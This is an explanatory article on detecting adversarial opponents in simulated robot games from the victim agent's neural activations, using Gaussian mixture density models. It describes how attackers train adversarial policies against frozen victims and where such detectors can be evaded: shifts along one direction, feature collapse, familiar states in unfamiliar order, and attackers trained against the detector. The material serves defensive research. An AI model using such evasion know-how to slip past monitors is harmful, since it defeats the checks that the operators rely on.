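# Detecting adversarial opponents in games from the victim's own network activations

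## Adversarial opponents and the idea of detecting them from inside the victim

An adversarial policy is a game-playing strategy that an attacker has trained, by machine learning, to beat one particular AI player. It need not play the game well. The standard example comes from You Shall Not Pass, a simulated contest between two humanoid robots in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained a new blocker against a runner that other researchers had already trained. The new blocker never stands up and lies on the ground with its limbs contorted, yet it wins 86% of episodes (complete plays of the game). An ordinary blocker, which stands and gets in the way, wins 47% against the same runner.

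The runner, which is the victim in this attack, usually falls over without the blocker touching it, and the effect almost disappears when the runner cannot see where the blocker is. The attack therefore works through the way the victim's neural network responds to seeing its opponent. This suggests that a possible defence is to record the network's activations during ordinary play, learn their normal range, and raise an alarm when an opponent pushes them outside it.

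### How the victims learned to play

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each timestep it receives an observation and takes an action, and it sometimes receives a reward. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network (a policy network) made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed function to it and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which stay the same during play, but the units' outputs, called activations, change at every timestep. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations per timestep, 64 from each of two layers.

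The games and the victims come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). Besides You Shall Not Pass, the attack experiments used Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper, and Sumo, in which two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" try to knock each other over. Each agent observes the angles, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints, so the opponent's posture is a direct input to the victim's network. Unlike the runner, the kickers and wrestlers have a memory of earlier timesteps.

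Bansal and colleagues trained these agents by self-play, in which agents improve together by competing against each other. Training against the newest version of the opponent worked badly because one side would pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked better. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a plain-language account of the same project, reports that agents still became tailored to particular opponents and failed against new ones. The team countered this by training against a more varied pool. *RoboStriker* (2026) still uses a version of self-play to train simulated humanoid boxers.

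Under the original rewards, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and nothing if it had fallen. The runner lost 1,000 points either way. The runner's training partners therefore had a good reason to stay upright. For the attack, Gleave and colleagues counted any stopped runner as a win for the blocker, so a blocker could win by lying down.

### Why a fixed victim is easy to attack

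Gleave and colleagues describe the contest as a two-player Markov game. It has a set of states $S$, action sets $A_\alpha$ for the adversary and $A_\nu$ for the victim, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward function for each player. Such games are hard to learn because a player's best action depends on what the other player does, and in self-play the other player keeps changing.

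Freeze the victim, and that difficulty goes away. Its policy $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$ is now a fixed set of probabilities over its actions in each state, so one can average over them:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

(For continuous actions, such as forces on joints, the sum becomes an integral.) The left-hand side contains no choice by the victim, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, like gravity or friction. This leaves a Markov decision process, the single-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning solves. The attacker looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R_\alpha$, where $R_\alpha$ is the adversary's reward at timestep $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. The adversary received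 a reward only at the end of the episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

The attacker does not need to know how the victim works. Gleave and colleagues assumed black-box access, in which the attacker can play the victim as often as it likes and watch what it does, but cannot read its weights or activations. They trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. This was less than 3% of the victims' training, which ran for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. The victim's weights were frozen during the attack. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Gleave compared such a victim to a chess player with amnesia, because anyone who could play that person repeatedly would eventually find a move that reliably provokes a blunder. Freezing is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems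 commonly validate a model and then fix its weights, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

The results varied considerably between games. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also stays on the ground and reliably beats its victims. In Sumo, a player who falls over loses at once, so the humanoid adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The same approach won only 62% and 45% of matches against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents won. The attack worked poorly with the four-legged ant robots. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because an ant adversary controls only 15 of the numbers its victim observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But ants are also harder to topple, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

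Unusual behavior alone does not explain the adversary's wins. In You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, opponents that moved randomly or stayed still won less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker in Kick and Defend, where the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of episodes. The goalkeeper wins that game whenever the kicker fails to score, so some of the adversary's success there may have little to do with its training.

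An adversarial policy can also look like sensible play. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, trained an adversary with added incentives to explore, and it won 83.91% of You Shall Not Pass episodes by learning to intercept the runner. A detector that relies on the opponent doing something bizarre might miss an adversary like this.

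Victims trained to resist one adversary have still lost to newly trained ones. When Gleave and colleagues trained the victim against their adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. They then repeated the attack on the retrained victim and obtained a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a far stronger player, KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. Earlier researchers had built an adversary that beat one version of KataGo in 97% of games. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the program's training, and the original adversary stopped winning. Further training of the adversary, using 8% as much compute as the defence, brought its win rate back to 92%. Two other defences also failed against newly trained adversaries.

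Retraining of this kind protects the victim from attacks that are already known. The main attraction of a detector fitted to ordinary play is that it needs no examples of attacks. However, it is not guaranteed to catch an attacker who knows about the detector and trains to evade it.

### What the detector has to decide

The defender operates the victim and has one clear advantage over the attacker, which is access to the inside of the network. Before deployment, the defender has the victim play benign opponents (ones not trained against this victim) and records the activations at every timestep. The defender then fits a statistical model of ordinary play to these recordings. During a real match, the model gives each new set of activations an anomaly score, which rises as the activations become less like the recorded ones. Without knowing who the opponent is, the defender must use the scores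 so far to decide whether to treat it as adversarial, early enough for the victim to change its behaviour and still win.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) sets out rules for a fair test of such a detector. The victim's policy is fixed, and the detector learns only from clean episodes. Its score $S_t$ for timestep $t$ uses only information available by the end of that step, and it raises an alarm whenever $S_t$ reaches a threshold. The threshold is chosen on a separate set of clean episodes because a model usually fits its own training data better than new data, so a threshold chosen on the training data would be too low and would cause more false alarms than the defender planned for.

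Their work concerns faults in sensors, motors and physical dynamics, which they introduce a third of the way through an episode. An adversarial opponent is present from the first timestep, so the defender has no clean data from the start of the match to compare with and has to rely entirely on recordings of earlier games.

Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The detection rate is the share of adversarial cases the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The defender can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary play, although the estimate holds only for opponents similar to those in the recordings. The defender needs real adversaries to measure the detection rate.

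Neither rate can be interpreted without knowing whether it is measured per timestep, per episode or per opponent. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of timesteps, and the defender treats an episode as hostile if any timestep is flagged. In *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023), the median Kick and Defend episode against ordinary goalkeepers lasted about 172 timesteps. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode of that length would be $1 - 0.99^{172}$, or 82%. In practice neighbouring timesteps resemble one another, so errors would cluster and the real figure would probably be lower, though it could still be far above 1%.

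Pooling evidence across timesteps can also help the defender. The best single-timestep classifier that Caulfield Curley and colleagues tried labelled about 71% of timesteps correctly, while a network that read whole episodes as sequences labelled about 98% of episodes correctly. Both learned from labelled examples of adversarial and ordinary play, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a detector fitted only to ordinary play would do.

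Flagging an opponent means making one decision about a player, possibly after several episodes, and the evidence is weakest for this task. Caulfield Curley and colleagues collected 4,500 episodes against adversarial goalkeepers and 4,500 against ordinary ones, enough to estimate per-episode rates fairly precisely. But each set came from only three goalkeepers. A fourth of either kind might behave quite differently, and more episodes against the first three would not help us find out.

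### Why checking the inputs is not enough

Most earlier work on attacks against reinforcement-learning agents assumed that the attacker tampers with what the agent receives. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, states the assumption that the attacker can reach the agent's observation channel or infer what passes through it. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the victim then acts on $s + a$ when the true state is $s$, where $a$ is a disturbance too small to notice. An adversarial opponent instead changes the state itself by moving its own body, and the victim observes that state correctly.

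*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car. Other drivers can affect what its camera records, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. The simulated games impose similar limits. Limbs cannot pass through each other, joints bend only so far, and a goalkeeper that leaves its area loses.

This removes the clue that tampering detectors rely on. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) defended Atari-playing agents against altered pixels. They trained a model to predict the current frame from previous frames and actions, ran the policy on both the predicted frame and the received one, and flagged an attack when the two led to very different actions. The method works because the attacker has replaced the true frame with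 something else. It should find little wrong with a blocker writhing on the floor, because the blocker's body obeys the simulation's physics. A good prediction would show much the same contorted posture, and the policy would respond equally badly to both frames.

Sensor faults create a similar mismatch between the world and the agent's observations of it, and detectors in reinforcement learning often target them. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for such detectors, includes corrupted and delayed observations as well as changes to the game's physics. An adversarial opponent does not corrupt the victim's observations or change the physics. The defender can still check whether the situation is unusual for this victim, because a posture can be physically possible and yet have almost never come up in self-play.

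The defender could also look for signs of an adversarial opponent in the victim's observations. The network computes its activations from the observations (including earlier ones, if it has a memory), so the activations cannot contain any information about the opponent that the observations lack. Caulfield Curley and colleagues found that their sequence classifier did about equally well with either. The reasons for using activations are more practical. In Kick and Defend, the victim receives 384 numbers per timestep, ranging from joint angles to forces, and many of them may not affect its next action. The network computes 128 activations from those numbers in order to choose an action, and an adversary can do harm only by influencing these activations. Caulfield Curley and colleagues also suggest that a detector built on activations might transfer more easily to other tasks, since it does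 not depend on what the observations in a particular game mean, but they leave that for future work.

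## How a density model turns activations into an anomaly score

To compute an anomaly score, the detector has to reduce the victim's 128 activations at each timestep to one number. One way to get such a number is to fit a density model, a probability distribution over all the activations the network might produce. The density is high where ordinary play often takes the network and low where it rarely does. If $h_t$ stands for the activations at timestep $t$ and $p$ for the density, the anomaly score is

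$$S_t = -\ln p(h_t)$$

Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, call this negative log-likelihood the "surprise" of observing those activations. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and does not change how activations rank from least to most unusual.

### Recording ordinary play and setting the threshold

The defender fits the model to some of the recordings of ordinary play and holds back the rest to set the threshold. Holding back whole episodes is better than holding back random timesteps. Neighbouring timesteps are so alike that a held-back one would get a low score almost automatically if the model had been fitted to its neighbours, and the model would look better than it is.

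The defender then scores the held-back episodes. To allow false alarms on 1% of timesteps, they set the threshold at the score that only 1% of held-back timesteps exceed. Mittag and colleagues set most of the thresholds in OOD-RL-Bench this way, at a high percentile of the scores from clean play, but for one detector they used the highest held-back score. Using the maximum gives fewer false alarms but makes the threshold depend on the one highest-scoring timestep. A percentile reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If 100 of 10,000 held-back timesteps lie above the threshold and all 100 come from two or three stumbles, another set of episodes could give a quite different threshold.

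### The mixture model and how to fit it

The simplest density model is a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill centred on the average activations. But a runner may sprint, swerve and regain its balance within a few seconds, and its activations may form a separate cluster each time. The average of the clusters could then be a place the network almost never visits. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) allows for this by adding up several hills:

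$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of hills, or components. The weight $w_k$ is the share of ordinary play that component $k$ accounts for, and the weights sum to 1. The vector $\mu_k$ is the component's centre, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ describes its width and tilt. In $d$ dimensions each Gaussian has the density

$$\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu, \Sigma) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\, |\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)\right)$$

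The defender has to decide how much detail to allow in $\Sigma$. A full covariance matrix records whether each pair of units tends to rise and fall together. A diagonal matrix keeps only the variance of each unit and sets all the other entries to zero, so each hill in the density can be wide or narrow along the axes but cannot tilt.

Fitting would be easy if we knew which component each timestep came from: we would take the mean and covariance of each group. The recordings carry no such labels. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, set out in general form, gets around this by alternating between two steps. The expectation step uses the current components to compute the probability that timestep $t$ came from component $k$:

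$$r_{tk} = \frac{w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h_t;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}(h_t;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

The maximisation step re-estimates every component from all the timesteps, weighting each timestep by $r_{tk}$. A component's new weight is the average of $r_{tk}$ over all timesteps, its new centre is the weighted mean, and its new covariance is the weighted covariance around that centre. The two steps repeat until almost nothing changes.

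Dempster and colleagues proved that the likelihood of the data never falls from one round of EM to the next. EM can still stop at a local maximum instead of the best possible fit. The result depends on the starting point, so it makes sense to run EM from several and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

EM can also overfit by shrinking a component onto a single timestep. The component's density there then grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. *Gaussian mixture models*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, warns that this can happen when components have too few points. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix, which keeps every component from becoming infinitely narrow.

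### An example with two units

Suppose the network had only two units and the runner's activations formed two clusters, one for running and one for balancing. (The numbers here are invented.) The running cluster contains 70% of timesteps and is centred on $(0, 0)$. Within it, each unit has variance 1 and the two units have a covariance of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The balancing cluster contains the other 30% and is centred on $(4, 0)$. Within it, the units vary independently, each with variance 0.25.

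Take the activations $(1, 1)$. For the running cluster, the determinant $|\Sigma|$ is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and the quadratic term in the exponent is $(1 - 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 1.11$. The cluster's density is therefore $e^{-0.56}/(2\pi \times 0.6) = 0.152$, which the weight of 0.7 reduces to 0.107. The balancing cluster is too far away to add anything noticeable. The score is $-\ln 0.107$, or about 2.24. The same calculation for three other points gives the following:

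| Activations | Weighted density, running cluster | Weighted density, balancing cluster | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.107 | about 0 | 2.24 |
| (4, 0) | about 0 | 0.191 | 1.66 |
| (1, −1) | 0.00125 | about 0 | 6.68 |
| (2, 0) | 0.00072 | 0.00006 | 7.15 |

In this mixture, about 1% of normal timesteps score above 6.3. With that threshold, the detector would flag $(1, -1)$ and $(2, 0)$ but not the other two.

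The point $(1, -1)$ is unusual only as a combination. It is common for either unit to be one standard deviation from its average, but during running the two units are almost never that far from their averages in opposite directions. A diagonal model sets the covariance of 0.8 to zero, so it gives both $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ a score of 3.19, and the detector cannot tell them apart.

A single Gaussian is not enough to model these two clusters. With the same overall mean and covariance, it would be centred on $(1.2, 0)$, in the gap between them, and would rate $(2, 0)$, also in the gap, as more normal than $(4, 0)$, the middle of the balancing cluster. In the mixture, the running cluster supplies 92% of the density at $(2, 0)$, so EM would count a timestep there as 0.92 of a timestep when re-estimating the running cluster and as 0.08 when re-estimating the balancing cluster.

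### One Gaussian in 128 dimensions

Two dimensions are a poor guide to 128, and the case of a single Gaussian makes it easiest to see why. With $K = 1$ the score becomes

$$-\ln p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} D^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi, \qquad D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Only $D^2$ depends on the activations, so ranking timesteps from least to most likely is the same as ranking them from largest to smallest $D$. $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which extends "how many standard deviations from the mean" to many correlated variables.

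If normal activations really do follow the Gaussian, we can work out what values of $D^2$ to expect. Define new coordinates $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$. This removes the correlations and rescales everything, so that each $z_i$ is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. In these coordinates

$$D^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_d^2$$

$D^2$ is a sum of $d$ such squares, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so $D^2$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. With 128 activations, $D^2$ at normal timesteps has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16, and 99% of its values fall below about 168. A defender who trusts the Gaussian can therefore take the threshold from a chi-squared table. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set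 thresholds this way for Atari-playing agents, with a separate Gaussian for each action.

Shifting the activations by $\delta$ standard deviations along one of the independent directions raises the average $D^2$ by $\delta^2$. A shift of five standard deviations in a single direction would be obvious if we looked at that direction alone, but it raises the average only from 128 to 153, and most timesteps would still pass. A shift of 0.8 standard deviations in all 128 directions raises it to 210, and the detector would flag nearly every timestep. An adversary that shifts the activations in one direction may therefore be harder to catch than one that shifts them slightly in every direction.

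Real activations often do not follow the Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that, in image classifiers where Mahalanobis detection worked badly, the features (the activations of the last layer before the output) had much heavier tails than the fitted Gaussians. With heavy tails, more than 1% of normal timesteps could exceed 168. A threshold set from held-back episodes does not depend on the Gaussian assumption, so it is safer even where the table is available.

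### How much data the fit needs

A full covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of units. For 128 units, each component needs 128 numbers for its centre and $128 \times 129 / 2 = 8{,}256$ for its covariance (the matrix is symmetric, so each pair counts once). Gleave and colleagues settled on 20 components with full covariance, which gives

$$20 \times (128 + 8{,}256) + 19 = 167{,}699$$

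parameters. The 19 are the weights, since the twentieth follows from the rest.

They recorded 20,000 timesteps against each opponent. If the fit uses all of them, the average component has 1,000 timesteps for estimating 8,384 parameters. Each timestep supplies 128 numbers, so a usable estimate may still be possible. But the timesteps are strongly correlated, and 20,000 of them make up only about 116 episodes at the median length that Caulfield Curley and colleagues recorded in Kick and Defend.

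We can calculate what too little data does to the scores. Suppose a Gaussian in 128 dimensions gets its mean and covariance from $m$ independent timesteps, with $m$ above 130. The timesteps in the fit always end up with an average $D^2$ of almost exactly 128, because the estimates adapt to them. New timesteps from the same distribution have a higher average:

$$128 \times \frac{m-1}{m-130} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

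For $m = 1{,}000$ this is 147. If the 1,000 timesteps are correlated and equivalent to only 200 independent ones, it is roughly 366, more than twice the chi-squared threshold of 168, and ordinary play would set off the alarm almost all the time. Setting the threshold on held-back episodes corrects the false-alarm rate, but the higher threshold gives an adversary more room to avoid detection.

The defender can record more episodes, which is easy in a simulator, or fit a smaller model. With diagonal covariance, the 20-component model has 5,139 parameters. With tied covariance, all components share one full matrix, and the model has 10,835 parameters. The tied model can still represent correlations if they are similar in every cluster.

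Another option is to compress the activations first. Postels and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. Cutting 128 dimensions to 20 would leave a full-covariance mixture of 20 components with 4,619 parameters. But PCA discards the directions in which ordinary play hardly varies, and an adversarial opponent can stand out most clearly there. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, an activation 0.1 from the mean in that direction adds 100 to $D^2$.

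### Choosing the size of the model

Adding components or covariance entries never lowers the best achievable likelihood on the fitting data, so likelihood alone would always select the largest model. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) charges for each parameter. In its usual modern form, which Weisstein, in *Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives,

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln \hat{L} + k \ln n$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the maximised likelihood, $k$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations. The model with the lowest BIC wins.

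For 20 components and 20,000 timesteps, full covariance has 162,560 more parameters than diagonal covariance, which adds about 1.61 million to the penalty. To offset this, the full model must raise the log-likelihood by about 805,000, or 40 per timestep, which means making the average timestep's density $e^{40}$ times higher. Fairly strong correlations among 128 units can produce such a gain.

However, BIC treats every timestep as independent evidence. *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) derives the criterion for independent observations from a family of distributions that does not include Gaussian mixtures. According to scikit-learn's documentation, BIC recovers the true number of components only with a large amount of independent data. Suppose the 20,000 timesteps are equivalent to 2,000 independent ones. The full model should then need a gain of about 309 per independent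 timestep, but BIC as usually calculated requires only 40. Correlated recordings therefore bias the choice towards models that are too large.

Held-out likelihood is a useful second check if the held-out data comes from separate episodes. Gleave and colleagues used both criteria to compare mixtures of 5 to 80 components. The 20-component model with full covariance ranked first on both for most pairings of game and victim, and second for the others.

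### When activations are too normal

A threshold on the score flags activations whose density is too low. When activations have many dimensions, a density that is too high can be just as suspicious.

A 128-dimensional Gaussian has its highest density at the mean, where $D^2$ is 0. A typical normal timestep has a $D^2$ of 128, so its density is lower by a factor of $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$. But normal activations are almost never close to the mean, because that region has far less volume than the space further out, and this outweighs its higher density. The chance of a $D^2$ below even 64 is less than one in a million. Nearly all normal timesteps lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{128}$, or 11.3, from the mean.

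Statisticians call this shell the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that it explained an embarrassing failure of image models. A model that had learned the density of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. They proposed a two-sided test, which flags an input when its score is far from the average score $\bar{S}$ of normal data in either direction:

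$$|S_t - \bar{S}| > \epsilon$$

The test sets $\epsilon$ by resampling held-out normal data. For our single Gaussian, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean accepting any $D^2$ between about 86 and 170, which is within about 42 of the average of 128. The test would catch activations at the Gaussian's mean, where $D^2$ is 0, but its upper limit would be slightly higher (170 instead of 168). On image datasets, it caught several of the difficult cases, although its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the density model used.

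Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis detectors often miss black or single-colour images, because these images contain little variation and produce small activations, which tend to have small Mahalanobis distances. Dividing each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians improved detection consistently across 44 image classifiers. An opponent that barely moves might have a similar effect on the victim's activations. But dividing by length discards the vector's magnitude, so the detector would miss an adversary that scaled up all the activations by the same factor.

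A two-sided test works less well for a mixture, because each component has its own shell and typical score. For example, a mixture in 128 dimensions might have two well-separated components of equal weight, one with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the other with 0.5. Normal timesteps from the narrow component score about 89 points lower than those from the wide one. A point at the centre of the wide component scores 64 points lower than that component's typical timesteps, so it falls between the two normal ranges, and a test with one upper and one lower limit would accept it. The defender could instead find the component most likely to have produced the timestep and check whether $D^2$ for that component is too small or too large. More generally, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that researchers had not yet made typicality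 work for judging single data points outside simple distributions.

A deeper objection to density as a measure of abnormality, raised by Le Lan and Dinh (2020) in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, is that density depends on the coordinates we choose, even when the model is flawless. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum $a$, which in ordinary play follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and then outputs $\tanh(a)$, which lies between −1 and 1. Each output corresponds to exactly one sum, so no information is lost. The density of the sum is 0.40 at $a = 0$ and 0.05 at $a = 2$, so $a = 2$ looks more anomalous. To get the density of the output, we divide by the slope of $\tanh$ at each point, which gives 0.40 at $a = 0$ and 0.76 at $a = 2$, so $a = 0$ now looks more anomalous.

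The two-sided test also depends on how the activations are represented, because it uses the same densities. Rescaling all the activations linearly is harmless, since it multiplies every density by the same factor. But recording a unit before rather than after its nonlinear function can change which opponents the detector flags. The defender has to justify that choice by testing, because the mathematics of density does not favour either option.

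### Differences that never reach the score

The score can only reflect input differences that change the activations. A layer of 64 units that reads 384 inputs computes 64 weighted sums, so the inputs can change in at least 320 independent directions without altering any of them. The physics of the game rules out many such changes, but probably not all. Training also tends to make the activations less sensitive to details that don't matter for the task, because ignoring them improves the network's performance.

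*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes the extreme case, feature collapse, in which a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same point. The two inputs must then have the same density, as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) notes, and no improvement to the GMM can separate them. In that paper's experiment, training the network under constraints that keep different inputs apart removed the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Doing this for a victim that is already trained and frozen would mean retraining it and then rechecking how well it plays.

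The defender can choose which layers to record. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so later layers can lose information about the original input but cannot regain it. Postels and colleagues found that densities from early layers were more likely to mark new data as unusual, while those from later layers behaved more like established measures of a model's uncertainty. Using earlier layers should therefore raise more false alarms about harmless novelty but miss fewer anomalies. Gleave and colleagues joined the activations from their two recorded layers into one vector, which keeps the information from each but doubles the number of dimensions.

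Scoring each timestep separately also misses anything unusual about the order of events. One fault in OOD-RL-Bench replaces each observation with one from up to ten timesteps earlier. Each delayed observation is normal on its own, so density detectors miss the fault, as Mittag and colleagues point out. An opponent that led the victim through familiar states in an unfamiliar order could go undetected for the same reason. Fitting the mixture to pairs of consecutive timesteps would help, but with 256 dimensions and 20 full-covariance components it would have 663,059 parameters, almost four times as many as the single-timestep mixture.

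If the activations exactly match those of ordinary play, the victim also acts as it would in ordinary play, so an adversary exploiting a collapsed feature cannot make the runner flail. But the ordinary action may be the wrong one. After Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner, new adversaries beat it by lying on the ground and tripping it. If a runner's network responds to a body in its path much as it responds to clear ground, its activations could look normal until contact.

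## What the victim's activations showed under attack

Gleave and colleagues fitted a mixture model to their victims' activations to find out why the attack works. They did not build a detector, but they suggest in their paper's closing discussion that the model might reveal an attack and that the victim could then switch to a more conservative policy. Their analysis is still the most direct evidence on whether such a detector could work.

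### Which opponents produced unlikely activations

In each game, the first victim played one ordinary opponent released by Bansal and colleagues. Gleave and colleagues fitted the 20-component mixture to some of the activations from these games and kept the rest for validation. The same victim also played both the adversary and an opponent that moved at random, as well as any other ordinary opponents available for that game. The researchers collected 20,000 timesteps against each and computed how likely the activations were under the mixture.

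The victim's activations were least likely against the adversary and only slightly more likely against random play. Other ordinary opponents produced activations almost as likely as those in the held-back recordings, except in Sumo Humans, the version of sumo with humanoid robots, where they were as unlikely as those produced by random play.

This exception matters a great deal to a defender because the evidence on new ordinary opponents comes from only two games. In Kick and Defend, two new goalkeepers looked normal, but in Sumo Humans, two new wrestlers did not. You Shall Not Pass came with only one trained runner and one trained blocker, so there was no second ordinary blocker to test.

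Nobody has established why sumo was different. In his interview with Filan, Gleave said that the ready-made wrestlers had quite different win rates against one another. Filan suggested that some might specialise in pushing the opponent out of the ring and others in tipping it over.

The choice of baseline may also have contributed. In sumo, both wrestlers have the same task, and the ordinary opponent used to fit the model had the same label as the victim, so the victim was apparently wrestling a copy of itself. In the other games, the ordinary opponent was the victim's training partner. In these models, "normal" therefore means normal against one very familiar opponent. A model fitted to games against all three wrestlers might have had a wider normal range, but Gleave and colleagues do not report one.

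### What an average over 20,000 timesteps can hide

Gleave and colleagues charted the likelihoods and stated only their order in the text. They describe random play as slightly more probable than the adversary, whereas Gleave told Filan that it was "much more likely". The two descriptions may be compatible, because the paper uses logarithms. If the average log-likelihood were −410 for the adversary and −400 for random play, the values would look close on a chart, but the density would typically be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times higher for random play. Gleave also mentioned that someone else had run this part of the study, so the paper's wording is probably more reliable.

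For detection, the spread of the scores matters more than the average. In a single 128-dimensional Gaussian, the anomaly scores of normal timesteps have a standard deviation of 8. Suppose an adversary raises the average score by 50, or more than six standard deviations. If every timestep's score rises by about that much, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per timestep will flag nearly all of them. If instead a tenth of the timesteps score 500 higher and the rest do not change, the same detector will flag only about 11% of timesteps.

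If those timesteps all come at the end of the episode, the alarm may be too late. This could happen because the victim observes its own joints as well as its opponent's, so a runner that is toppling over will probably have unusual activations whatever its opponent is doing. Runners usually fall against the adversary and rarely lose to a random opponent, so some of the difference in activations between those two opponents may reflect the victim's failure. Gleave and colleagues could have checked this by scoring only the timesteps before the victim lost its balance, or by plotting the score over an episode, but they report neither.

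The error bars on the chart are 95% confidence intervals, but the paper does not explain how they were calculated. If the calculation treated all 20,000 timesteps as independent, the intervals are too narrow. A confidence interval for an average narrows with the square root of the number of independent observations, so if the recordings contain as much information as 2,000 independent timesteps, the intervals should be 3.2 times as wide. In the extreme case where each episode of 172 timesteps (the median length in Kick and Defend) counts as one observation, they should be 13 times as wide. The gap between the adversary and ordinary play would probably survive such a correction, but the slight gap between the adversary and random play might not.

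Wider intervals would still say nothing about how much the next adversary might differ from this one.

### What the t-SNE plots add

Gleave and colleagues also drew maps of the activations with t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It places points from a high-dimensional space on a flat page and tries to keep close neighbours together. For every pair of timesteps $i$ and $j$, it first computes

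$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

This is large when the activations $h_j$ are close to $h_i$. The method then moves the points on the page until their closeness there matches these values as well as possible. The user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the method adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ around each point to give it that many.

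The maps used 5,000 timesteps per opponent. Gleave and colleagues discuss one Kick and Defend victim in detail. Its activations against the adversary, the random opponent and an ordinary goalkeeper occupy clearly separate regions. They are most widely scattered against the adversary and least against the ordinary goalkeeper. The other victims' maps also clearly separate the adversary from an ordinary opponent.

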